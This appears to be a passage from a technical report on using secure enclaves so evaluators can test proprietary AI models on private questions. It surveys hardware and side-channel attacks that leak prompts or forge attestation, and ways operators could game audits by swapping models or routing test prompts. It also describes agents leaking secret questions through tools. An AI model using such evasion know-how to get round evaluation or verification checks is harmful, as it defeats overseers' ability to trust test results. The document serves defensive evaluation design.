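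With Meta's service, the user's device does more of the checking. It contains AMD's root key and verifies the chip's signature, the nonce and the software versions itself. Cloudflare keeps the log, which protects users from secret changes by Meta. But the log is a simple list, not a Merkle tree (a structure of nested hashes in which altering any entry changes the hash at the top), so users have to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite it. NCC Group (2025) separately reviewed attestation, logging and GPU configuration.

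Meta keeps the model weights private but records their hash in the log. An operator could use the same method to show an evaluator that it hadn't swapped the model. It would publish the hash of the weights behind its ordinary API, and the enclave's attestation would include the hash of the weights the enclave had loaded. The evaluator would then only have to trust the operator's statement about what the ordinary API runs.

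The Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper treats the user's ability to audit the software as optional, and acknowledges that without it the user must trust the model's owner. The paper also allows either the user to encrypt the prompt directly to the enclave, or the service provider to decrypt the prompt first and forward it, which would let the provider log everything. Only a system with direct encryption and open source code would protect a private test set from the operator.

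### Is there an attested API?

As of late 2026, no leading AI developer appears to offer attested inference through its public API. The services from Apple, Google and Meta handle requests from phones and messaging apps. Evaluators can't use a test program to query a model of their choice through these services, and the model behind a writing assistant may differ from the one developers can buy access to.

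Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, only the customer's keys can unlock content stored with the company, but OpenAI doesn't mention attestation in its announcement. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads an OpenAI team working on private infrastructure, discusses enclaves and remote attestation in *Improving Safety with Privacy* but describes the field as an open area of exploration. Anthropic says it is researching and building confidential inference.

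Cohere, a smaller developer of proprietary models, comes closer with Model Vault Encrypted. It uses confidential computing to protect prompts and responses even from the company that operates the infrastructure. An evaluator testing a Cohere model would most need to know whether the design also excludes Cohere, and whether evaluators can verify that themselves.

The low overhead suggests that speed is no longer the main obstacle. An operator would still have to open part of its software to inspection, give up the remote access its engineers use to fix problems, and find a way to detect misuse without reading prompts. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* nevertheless gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

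## How prompts can still leak from an enclave

Attacks on secure enclaves usually require something outsiders lack, such as physical access to the server or control of its hypervisor. Whoever hosts the server has both. An operator that rents machines from a separate cloud company would need that company's help, but one that runs its own data centres could act alone. An evaluator therefore can't dismiss an attack just because it involves opening the server.

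### Tapping the memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts what it writes to an enclave's memory, but an interposer can record the ciphertexts or redirect them.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, records memory traffic. It targets SGX, an older kind of Intel enclave that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the equipment's cost at under $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the team extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes. A second attack, Battering RAM, redirects the traffic so that several addresses lead to the same place in memory. Intel's *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks*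 acknowledges that this gave the researchers read and write access to SGX-protected memory. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the module used in the attack costs less than 50 euros.

WireTap and Battering RAM work only with DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail, an attack from the WireTap team, works with the newer DDR5. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues also attacked AMD's Zen 5 chips and took signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an estimate of about $170,000 in earlier work.

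*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the decision to encrypt memory deterministically on server chips, which means the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Someone watching the memory traffic can't decrypt a value but can recognise it when it reappears. Chuang and colleagues used this to extract the secret key of the Intel program that certifies attestation keys. While signing, the program looks up table entries in an order that depends on its key, so they could work out the key from a single signature by recognising the encrypted entries. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server version protects up to a terabyte.

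Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires the attacker to compromise the operating system's kernel. That is an obstacle for an intruder, but the server's owner already controls the kernel.

Intel and AMD both responded that their enclaves aren't meant to stop physical attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, and it gave the same answer about an earlier report of memory aliasing. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't fix the encryption on existing processors. Evaluators will therefore have to work with vulnerable chips for years.

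### What a stolen attestation key allows

An attestation report is convincing only because the signing key never leaves the chip. An operator that has extracted a key can sign reports on an ordinary server with no enclave. When the evaluator sends its nonce, the server creates its own connection key, copies in the measurement of the publicly reviewed software, and signs the result, which passes all of the evaluator's checks.

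The evaluator then sends the mathematics problem. The server decrypts it, saves a copy and passes it to the real model, which returns the answer, 113, at normal speed. Reviewing the source code and reproducing the build don't help, because the reviewed program never runs.

The same trick defeats the attestation of AI chips. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and a language-model front end passed the check while running without any enclave protection. They didn't have to break the GPU, because its attestation was genuine. They used a forged report from the main processor to hide that the GPU belonged to another machine.

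If the evaluator accepts reports from any genuine chip, one stolen key is enough, since the operator can buy a server, extract its key and use the key elsewhere. The evaluator can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from particular processors in known places. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it looks after, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) presents a way to prove that a confidential machine is in a known data centre. Both rely on the honesty of whoever guards the building. If the operator owns the data centre, its endorsement adds little assurance beyond what its contract already provides.

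Moving the server to the evaluator's office would reverse the problem, because an evaluator with $1,000 of equipment could then try to extract the model's weights. A data centre run by a third company suits both sides better, because the operator would need the host's help to get the questions and the evaluator would need it to get the weights.

### Attacks through the host's software

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) obtained the secret behind AMD's attestation keys without opening the server. Their attack works on EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP, and requires control of the host and its stored firmware.

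AMD derives the signing key from a root secret by repeated hashing. Write $s_{255}$ for the root secret and compute

$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

for each lower number. Firmware with security version 10 gets $s_{10}$, from which nobody can work back to $s_{11}$. But the root secret yields every value in the chain, and an attacker who has it can sign a report for any version, including versions that fix known flaws. An evaluator should refuse reports from Milan chips however recent their firmware appears to be.

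Other flaws let the host interfere with a genuine enclave. Shen and Qin's survey includes RMPocalypse and Fabricked, which exploit an AMD server's startup process. AMD has issued updates for several such flaws, and the version numbers in a report show whether a chip has those updates. Another attack in the survey doesn't change the report. The host gives the virtual machine a description of its hardware, which can include small programs. Startup measurements don't cover this description, so a malicious host can use it to inject code into the enclave's operating system.

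Intel's protection depends on the TDX module, trusted firmware that handles every request from the host to a protected virtual machine. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes the module's code as amounting to an entire operating system. The reviewers wrote proof-of-concept exploits for bugs as they found them and also used Google's Gemini to search the code. AI models will probably keep finding flaws in firmware like this, so an evaluator should check the version numbers on the day of the test, even if the same machine passed a month earlier.

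### Reading a prompt from memory accesses

The software attack most relevant to a private test set targets the tokenizer, a program that looks up pieces of a prompt in a large table before the model processes the text. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that a host controlling the hypervisor can observe which parts of the table the tokenizer touches. The order of the lookups reveals the words even though the memory stays encrypted, and the attack doesn't need a stolen key or a firmware bug.

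The attack was tested on 500 one-sentence questions, each processed only once, on an Intel server. With the open model Llama 3.2, it recovered 287 perfectly, and the recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original. With Gemma 3, it recovered 316 perfectly, with 94.2% average similarity. The tokenizer normally runs on the main processor, so a confidential GPU wouldn't have prevented the attack.

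An attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights. Hornetz and colleagues note that keeping the vocabulary secret would block the attack as they present it. That may reassure some users of private AI services, but it would not protect an evaluator from the model's owner, who already knows the vocabulary.

The attack has limits. The virtual machine in the test had one processor core and ran small models with llama.cpp, a popular open-source program. A server handling many prompts at once would probably give a much noisier signal. The attacker must also first find the table in memory, which took about six hours and thousands of specially chosen prompts. An enclave that accepted prompts only from the evaluator would make this preparation harder.

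A better defence is to make the tokenizer's memory accesses look the same whatever the text. Hornetz and colleagues tested a lookup table that does this. It was 52 to 369 times slower than an ordinary one, but each token still took only microseconds, so a 250-token question would take at most a few milliseconds longer. *OTRO* (2026) develops another tokenizer on the same principle. Alternatively, the evaluator could run the tokenizer on its own computer if the enclave accepted and returned token numbers.

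Hornetz and colleagues told Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about the attack in November 2025. Intel doesn't count such side channels as breaches of TDX. AMD also calls them out of scope for its own chips in *SNPeek*, its response to a toolkit for finding leaks of this type, though it has added features to Zen 5 that address some of them.

Software inside the enclave can also pass a prompt to the host. A protected virtual machine shares some unencrypted memory with the host so that it can use devices such as network cards and disks. The evaluator's messages are encrypted when they cross this shared memory, but debugging output is readable if the serving program sends it to an unencrypted disk, as is a prompt cache moved there to free up memory. Reviewers therefore have to check the logging, caching and disk encryption settings as well as the code.

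### Lengths and timing

An attacker on the network can learn the lengths of a response's tokens without access to the server. Chat services usually stream a response, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the letters but adds a fairly constant amount to the length. If a model streams "The answer is 113." as five separate tokens, an observer can work out that their lengths, including spaces, are 3, 7, 3, 4 and 1.

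Microsoft's post *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a 2024 attack by Weiss and colleagues that inferred token lengths from the sizes of encrypted packets and in many cases reconstructed the response. In the research paper behind the post, also called *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to recognise a prompt's topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. They tested 28 models and often scored above 98% on AUPRC, a measure on which 100% means finding every conversation on the chosen topic with no false alarms.

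A leaked topic reveals much less than a leaked question, and the operator probably already knows the topic of a mathematics benchmark. But when an evaluator's questions are classified, even the fact that 300 of them concern one particular pathogen may be secret.

The operator can also test a guess by running the suspected question through its own copy of the model and comparing the response's token lengths with those it recorded. If the model is set to give the same response each time, a match over 200 tokens would leave little doubt that the evaluator had asked that question. This would expose an evaluator's reuse of a known question, but it wouldn't reveal one the operator had never seen.

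Model providers have tried several defences against Whisper Leak. CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic* gives the measured effects:

- Padding the messages lowered the classifier's score by only about 4.5 percentage points.
- Sending tokens in batches worked very well for some models but hardly at all for others, such as GPT-4o-mini.
- Adding fake packets made the attack less effective and used up to three times as much bandwidth.

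None of these stopped the attack completely. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have deployed countermeasures.

These providers want to keep streaming because people like to see a response appear. An evaluator's program grades finished responses, so it can turn streaming off without losing anything. An observer can then see only each response's total length and total time. To hide the length, the enclave can pad every response to the same size. At 64 kilobytes each, 1,000 responses come to only 64 megabytes. To hide the individual times, the enclave can return all the responses together when the last one is finished.

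Homomorphic encryption and MPC also reveal lengths, but they normally follow a fixed sequence of operations, so a prompt's content doesn't affect how long each step takes. With Oblivious HTTP, the relay could try to classify streamed responses by topic.

### Shared caches and guessed tokens

Another customer of the same server may be able to find out what an evaluator asked. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) examines servers whose customers share a prompt cache. A customer who guesses the opening of another customer's prompt gets a slightly faster response if the guess is right, and can then extend the guess a little at a time. The operator can open an account and do this too, even if it can't see inside the enclave.

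The remedy is to give the evaluator a separate cache or none. If each 250-token question follows the same 1,000 tokens of instructions, a server without a cache has to process 1,250 tokens per question instead of 250, which is five times as many. Writing a long response usually takes far longer than processing the prompt, though. An enclave that serves only one evaluator can keep its cache, because no other user can time it.

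Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model, causes a related leak. A fast method proposes several tokens at once, and the large model checks them. Text arrives in bursts when it is predictable and slowly when it isn't, so the timing reveals something about the content. Carlini and Nasr, cited by Hornetz and colleagues, measured response times and found that an eavesdropper could learn limited information, such as the topic.

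Some versions draw their proposals from a store of existing text. Schneier, in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, reproduces the abstract of a paper whose attack extracted confidential text from such a store at more than 25 tokens per second. An evaluator should keep its own prompts out of any such store. The paper proposes padding and sending all the tokens from one round together as defences. Turning streaming off also hides the bursts.

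### When the operator checks its own machine

An operator that controls the verification may not need any of these attacks. Cloud customers often rely on a verification service to check the chip's report and give them a signed token confirming that the enclave is genuine. If the operator runs that service, as Google did in the 2026 Gemini pilot, it could issue a token for a machine with no enclave. The evaluator can avoid relying on the token by asking for the original report and checking it against the chip maker's certificates.

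The chip's signature can also be genuine while the list of approved software is wrong. A verifier compares the measurement in the report with reference values, which are the hashes of the programs it accepts. If the operator supplies these values, it could include the hash of a version that logs prompts. The evaluator therefore needs to get the expected hash independently of the operator, ideally by building the reviewed source code itself.

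Neither check is enough if the operator also designed the chip. Apple's rule of relying on at least two separate vendors would help, provided the evaluator can verify each one.

Even so, attestation by the operator gives more assurance than a promise of zero data retention. To cheat, somebody would have to approve a false measurement or sign a false token, and the evaluator could keep that token as evidence. An employee who turned on a debugging log by accident couldn't produce a false token. Operator attestation therefore protects reasonably well against carelessness, but an operator willing to commit fraud can get around it.

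### The cryptography underneath

Enclaves also depend on the same kinds of public-key cryptography as the rest of the internet. AMD's chips sign their reports with ECDSA, a widely used signature method. The evaluator and the enclave use a key exchange to agree on the secret key that encrypts their messages.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name any algorithms, but said the weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards, pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to Anthropic's November papers on lattices. Two days earlier, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had called the discovery behind the official warnings "valid" and said it concerned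 algorithms now in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

The announcement doesn't show that anyone can break an enclave, and the public can't tell whether enclaves use an affected algorithm. An evaluator can still plan for a break, and the danger would depend on which part fails.

If someone broke the signature method, they could forge reports without stealing a key from a chip. That would endanger future tests but not finished ones, because a forged report has to reach the evaluator before the evaluator sends the questions. For a fix, the evaluator would probably have to wait for chip makers to change their hardware or firmware.

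A broken key exchange would also expose past tests, because the host carries all the encrypted messages and could store them to decrypt later, which is called a harvest-now-decrypt-later attack. WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* quotes the US National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. The key exchange is easier to replace, though. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. An evaluator can insist on the same protection for the connection to the enclave.

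OpenAI and Anthropic, which are keeping their methods secret, also operate models that evaluators want to test. Either company seems very unlikely to use such a discovery to read a mathematics benchmark. An evaluator with classified questions has more reason to be cautious and shouldn't send them without post-quantum key exchange.

### Attackers and remedies

| Attacker | What the attacker needs | What can leak | Remedy |
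|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who carries the traffic | Packet sizes and times | Topic and length, sometimes parts of the response | No streaming; messages of equal size |
| Another customer | An account on the same server | Prompts, by repeated guessing | A separate cache, or an enclave for one evaluator |
| Host, using software | Control of the hypervisor | Most of a prompt's text, on Intel TDX | A tokenizer with uniform memory accesses |
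| Host, using old AMD firmware | An EPYC Milan server | The root secret, and then every prompt sent to a false enclave | Refusing reports from Milan chips |
| Host, using an interposer | Physical access and a modified kernel | Attestation keys, and then every prompt sent to a false enclave | An independent data centre and a list of accepted chips |
| Operator as verifier | Control of the tokens or reference values | Every prompt | The chip's original report and an independently built hash |
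| Anyone who breaks the key exchange | Recorded traffic | Past and future prompts | Post-quantum key exchange |

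## Evaluations already run inside enclaves

Rajore and colleagues' TRUCE tests showed in 2024 that a confidential H100 can run a small open model at almost full speed. They didn't show whether two organisations that both have secrets could agree on an evaluation and run it together. Three organisations rehearsed that process later that year.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot by OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The pilot used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests, so no real secrets were at risk.

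Each side ran a server with PySyft, OpenMined's program for computing on data that belongs to someone else. Each server held the real asset and a mock version with the same format but invented content. A researcher could write and debug the evaluation code on the mocks without using the real model or questions. The researcher then submitted the code with policies on which inputs it could use, how it could run and who would receive the output. Staff on both sides reviewed and signed the code.

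The enclave was a machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU. Once both sides had approved the code, their servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the test, returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

The test, which used five rows of public data, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the test. The total excludes the work before the call, when each side had to set up a cluster of servers and change its firewall rules. Participants said the process exposed them to too much technical detail, and they wanted something closer to the padlock in a web browser.

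The pilot didn't hide the model's architecture from the outside researcher. That did no harm with GPT-2, whose architecture is public, but a developer would be unlikely to accept it for a model whose architecture is secret.

### Tying the audit to the model that users get

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, started from a user's problem. A developer could pass an audit with one model and then serve another, so how does a user know that the audited model is the one answering? Their design has three protocols, each of which runs in an enclave:

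1. Preparation, which is optional, takes the developer's model $M$ and makes a smaller version $M_q$ by storing the weights with fewer bits. The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the two.
2. In the audit, the developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result $R$, with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model, code and questions.
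3. In the serving step, the developer loads the model into an enclave that users can query. This enclave hashes the model and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the audited one. With every response, the user receives a signed statement that covers the model, the prompt, the response and $R$.

Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a developer can't swap the model behind such a service without breaking the enclave or finding a flaw in its software. The statements from the first two steps go into a public log. The statement that comes with each response goes only to the user, who can later show it to a regulator as evidence of what the audited model said.

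The preparation step gives less assurance. It proves that $M_q$ came from $M$, but an audit of $M_q$ is informative about $M$ only if the two behave alike. In the prototype, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU scored 58.9%. The 4-bit model scored about the same outside the enclave, so the enclave didn't cause the gap. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to the lower precision and a different limit on prompt length.

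They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which gave the prototype ordinary processor cores but no GPU:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper's conclusion gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but according to the table, that is the ratio for 4 cores without an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Nearly all of this difference comes from running without a GPU. Compared with the same number of cores without an enclave, the enclave was only about 10% slower, and it cost about twice as much because it needed a larger machine.

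A test with 1,000 questions and 5,000 generated tokens per question would take 31 days and cost $290 on this prototype, compared with seven hours and $6 on the GPU. MPC would need almost two years for the same test on a model of similar size. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version with confidential GPUs might cost as little as five times the normal price. That now looks pessimistic, since Asad and Grunseid measured losses of a few per cent on well-configured Blackwell GPUs.

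Amazon both makes and hosts the Nitro hardware, so everyone has to trust Amazon. Running the audit on enclaves from several makers would let readers choose which maker's signature to trust. But each enclave would hold the questions and the weights, and a flaw in any one could expose both, so a single well-chosen enclave is probably better for a private test set.

### The Gemini trial

Both of these projects used public models and public questions. In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside evaluators test a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on questions they wanted to keep from Google. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the result on 27 August. The choice of model was cautious, since Flash Lite had been generally available for about a year and Google had presented it as the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini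 2.5 family.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that audits AI developers, ran the first evaluation. Its prompts came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) then ran an evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

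Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model's owner collects its weights and inference code, and the evaluator collects its prompts and evaluation code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of the software it is running.
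4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party uploads a mock of its model or benchmark for the other to practise on. When the interface is a standard one, they can skip this and just name it.
5. Each party uploads its real asset and its code, with the secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each party reads what it can of the other's code. An attached check confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. If satisfied, the party sends its approval to the enclave.
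7. The enclave runs the code once it has both approvals, and releases the result to whichever party or parties they chose at the start.

The trial ran on a Google Cloud virtual machine with Intel TDX and one 80 GB H100 GPU. Google's model server received the prompts through a Unix domain socket, a connection between two programs on the same machine. The server therefore didn't need network access to answer a prompt, although this alone doesn't prevent it from opening a network connection.

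The report gives the computing overhead as less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, and the team didn't measure it in the trial. It is plausible for a single GPU, since Rajore and colleagues measured about 1% on the same type of chip, but it is weak evidence of the overhead for a model that needs many GPUs.

### Approving code that neither side can read in full

An enclave protects a customer from the machine's owner, but a double-blind evaluation also has to protect two customers of the same enclave from each other. Trask and colleagues approach this through the millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could both inspect a short program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, and send in their balances.

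This works because the whole program is public. In an evaluation, each side wants to inspect the other's code but keep its own private, because the inference code may reveal how the company built its model and the grading code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for.

The proposed solution is to break the code into basic operations that aren't secret individually. A language model's inference code is mostly a long sequence of calls to functions in an open-source library such as PyTorch, which adds, multiplies and reshapes arrays of numbers. The company's secret is which functions it calls and in what order. The company may therefore hide these calls, provided that a tool called syft-restrict confirms that each one uses a function from an allow-list of functions that can't send data anywhere. A hidden line may multiply two matrices, but the check would reject one that opened a network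 connection or wrote to a shared disk.

The same rule applies to the evaluator, but the list for the evaluator's code must also exclude functions that could leak the model's weights. Otherwise, hidden grading code that can return any array could return the weights labeled as scores.

An allow-list blocks the obvious ways for questions to leak, but not all of them. Hidden inference code can always influence the response, so it could, for example, encode a question in the wording of an answer. This is harmless as long as only the evaluator receives the answers, but if the parties also send detailed results to the operator, the questions could leak through those results.

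Timing is harder to control. Suppose the hidden code does extra multiplications whenever the next bit of a stored prompt is 1. Every function it calls is on the list, but the host could infer the bit from how long the GPU stays busy. A 1,000-character question might compress to 2,000 bits, which would take about half an hour to leak at one bit per second. Only a malicious operator would do this, and it would have to write the code in advance and have its own staff watch the machine. An evaluator with classified questions should still ask for a fixed schedule of computation, or for code it can read in full.

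### What Google and the evaluators saw

In its evaluation, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the outputs and had its own staff grade them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses in either evaluation, and that neither evaluator saw the weights.

AVERI did give Google a confidential report on the outcome, with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises an account by AVERI's Carly Tryens. Such a report could reveal part of the test if it quoted prompts or described them closely. But the evaluator decides what to disclose, which is much better than relying on the operator not to retain queries it has seen.

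The partners published the method without any scores for Gemini, which limits what outsiders can learn from the trial. If AVERI had published results on a few hundred public prompts, anyone could have sent the same prompts to the ordinary API and checked whether the model behaved the same way.

The public accounts also come almost entirely from participants. Half of the 30 people who signed the joint report list Google as an affiliation, including Andrew Trask, who leads OpenMined. OpenMined names Google among PySyft's early funders. AVERI took no payment for the work. MINT Research says its policy rules out cash from frontier AI companies, but it accepts API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind. These ties don't make the accounts unreliable, and the joint report discusses its own weaknesses openly. But no one without a stake in the project has yet tried to extract the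 prompts from such a system and reported the result.

### How far the guarantees were cryptographic

The joint report describes "cryptographic guarantees that an evaluator's prompts are not shared with the model owner". Isaac and colleagues similarly write that Google's system can "cryptographically verify" that the prompts and the model stay private.

Cryptography protected the prompts on their way to the enclave and in the machine's main memory, and it produced the signature on the list of running software. But encryption can't establish that the software didn't pass a prompt on after decrypting it. To establish that, AVERI needed to know what the code did, and Trask and colleagues report three obstacles.

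The most serious limitation was Google's own code. The allow-list works only if the model consists of functions from open-source libraries, and rewriting Gemini this way would have taken too much engineering for the project, so some proprietary functions remained that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it, relying on Google's assurance that those functions did nothing with the prompts except answer them.

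The other two obstacles concern the attestation. Outsiders can't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Google does publish the expected hashes, and outside parties have validated the build process.

In the trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, built the operating system and vouched for the result, so a malicious Google could have read AVERI's prompts without help from Intel or Nvidia. Trask and colleagues' own design is stricter and relies on no central verification service, so the host couldn't read a prompt without the chip maker's help.

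The phrase "cryptographic guarantees" therefore describes the design more accurately than the trial. An ordinary logging mistake elsewhere at Google couldn't have captured the prompts, but if Google had been willing to falsify its own attestation, only a contract and Google's reputation would have protected AVERI.

Most of this can be fixed. The 2024 rehearsal ran on Azure, and Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation, so neither the model's supplier nor the evaluator vouched for the enclave. Google could likewise put Gemini on another company's cloud, or it could give evaluators Intel's original report to check for themselves. The second option is probably easier to get, because the first would put Google's weights in a competitor's data center. The unreadable code would take longer to fix, because someone has to rewrite the model's layers, perhaps again for each new generation. Trask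 and colleagues list all three problems as future work.

### Is it the model that customers use?

AVERI tested the weights that Google loaded into the enclave. None of the seven steps compares those weights with the ones behind Google's public API. An operator might upload an old version by mistake, or deliberately upload one that it had trained to behave especially well.

An operator can choose a favourable version without lying to the evaluator. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, before releasing a model. MINT Research identifies the developer as Meta, and the joint report adds that the developer then published the top scorer. An operator could do much the same with an enclave by having several variants tested in secret and disclosing only one.

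The design by Schnabl and colleagues would solve this, because the serving enclave will not load a model with the wrong hash. But it works only if customers' responses also come from enclaves, and no leading developer appears to offer that through its public API.

Without enclaves, an evaluator could query the public API and try to infer the model from the responses. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines such tests and finds none that is reliable against a determined provider. The provider can recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the right model. It can also send a random share of requests to a cheaper model, which weakens statistical tests. Suppose the cheaper model gives a noticeably different answer to 30% of prompts. If it handles one request in ten, only 3% of the answers change, and the evaluator may not be able to distinguish that change from the usual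 variation between runs.

Some tests avoid this problem by examining the model's internals, but *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that hosted services rarely give outsiders access to internal activations or records of the computation. It proposes using only the reasoning summaries that some services return with their answers.

Spot checks with verifiable computation look more promising. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks a small fraction of requests this way and reports a throughput loss of less than 1%. The system is designed to catch operators who cheat to save money, for example by serving a cheaper model or one with less precise weights. Such an operator has to cheat on many requests to save much, so a small sample will catch it.

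Like a zero-knowledge proof, a check of this kind doesn't hide the prompt from the operator, so it is no use for private questions. But an evaluator could combine it with an enclave, putting its private questions to the model in the enclave and sending public prompts to the API, which would return proofs with its answers. If the proofs and the enclave's attestation both referred to the same hash of the weights, the private results would apply to the model that customers were using. Nobody appears to have tried this combination on a commercial model.

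### The system around the weights

The two systems can still differ even if their weights match. The operator may add a system prompt, which gives the model hidden instructions on how to behave, before a customer's message reaches it. Filters may block the message or the response. The operator may also run the model at lower precision to save money, or send some requests to a different model, as happened when questions meant for Claude Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8.

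Results on safety tests such as AILuminate depend heavily on the product's system prompt and filters. If the bare model gives harmful answers to 50 of 1,000 prompts and the operator's filter catches 80% of those answers, customers would see 10. The first number is the better guide to what happens if someone steals the weights or gets past the filter, while the second describes the product. An evaluator should know which it is measuring, but Trask and colleagues don't specify whether the trial included the system prompt and filters.

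To test the product in an enclave, the operator would have to load the filters and the system prompt along with the model, and the attestation would have to cover all of them. The result would also go out of date quickly, because a company may keep the same weights for months but change a filter within a day of discovering a new form of misuse. An evaluator could sensibly test the bare model with the full private set, then repeat a smaller sample with the filters on whenever the filters change substantially.

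### Models that need many GPUs

The Gemini trial needed only one GPU. A model with a trillion parameters would need 13 GPUs of the same type just to store its weights, which take up about 1,000 GB at 8 bits per parameter. Newer GPUs have more memory, but the largest models still run across several servers. Trask and colleagues name encrypted multi-server clusters as their next milestone.

Encrypting the traffic between servers hides its content, but anyone who runs the network can still measure its volume and timing. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that these patterns could reveal proprietary information about the model. The patterns could also expose prompts if the model's experts are on different servers, because the traffic then depends on the text. The model's owner, who knows its routing rules, could compare the observed pattern with the one a suspected question would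 produce. Padding the traffic so that every server always sends the same amount would prevent this but slow the model down.

The evaluator also mustn't learn too much about how the operator has divided up the model. The joint report suggests deferred execution, in which the evaluator's code describes the operations to run and the enclave later runs them on the real model. The evaluator can then write a test without seeing the architecture, which would fix the main weakness of the 2024 pilot.

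According to Trask and colleagues, most of the effort in an enclave evaluation goes into legal agreements and code review, and a larger system brings more code to review. Renting the hardware is a minor expense by comparison. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, a ten-hour test on 32 GPUs would cost $960. In later tests, the parties can reuse a contract and need to review only the code that has changed. Standard contracts and a standard enclave image would probably save evaluators more time than faster chips would. NIST, the American standards agency, plans to use PySyft in evaluations that protect both the developer's and the data owner's assets, and to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

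### Tests with tools and the internet

The Gemini trial used single prompts, but evaluators increasingly test agents, models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions one such test, which the institute ran with its South Korean counterpart to examine whether agents could complete routine work without leaking sensitive data.

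A tool that reaches outside the enclave conflicts with the rule that nothing may leave it. An agent that gets stuck on a secret question may paste part of it into a search engine. If the agent is a Gemini model and the search engine is Google's, the operator receives that part of the question.

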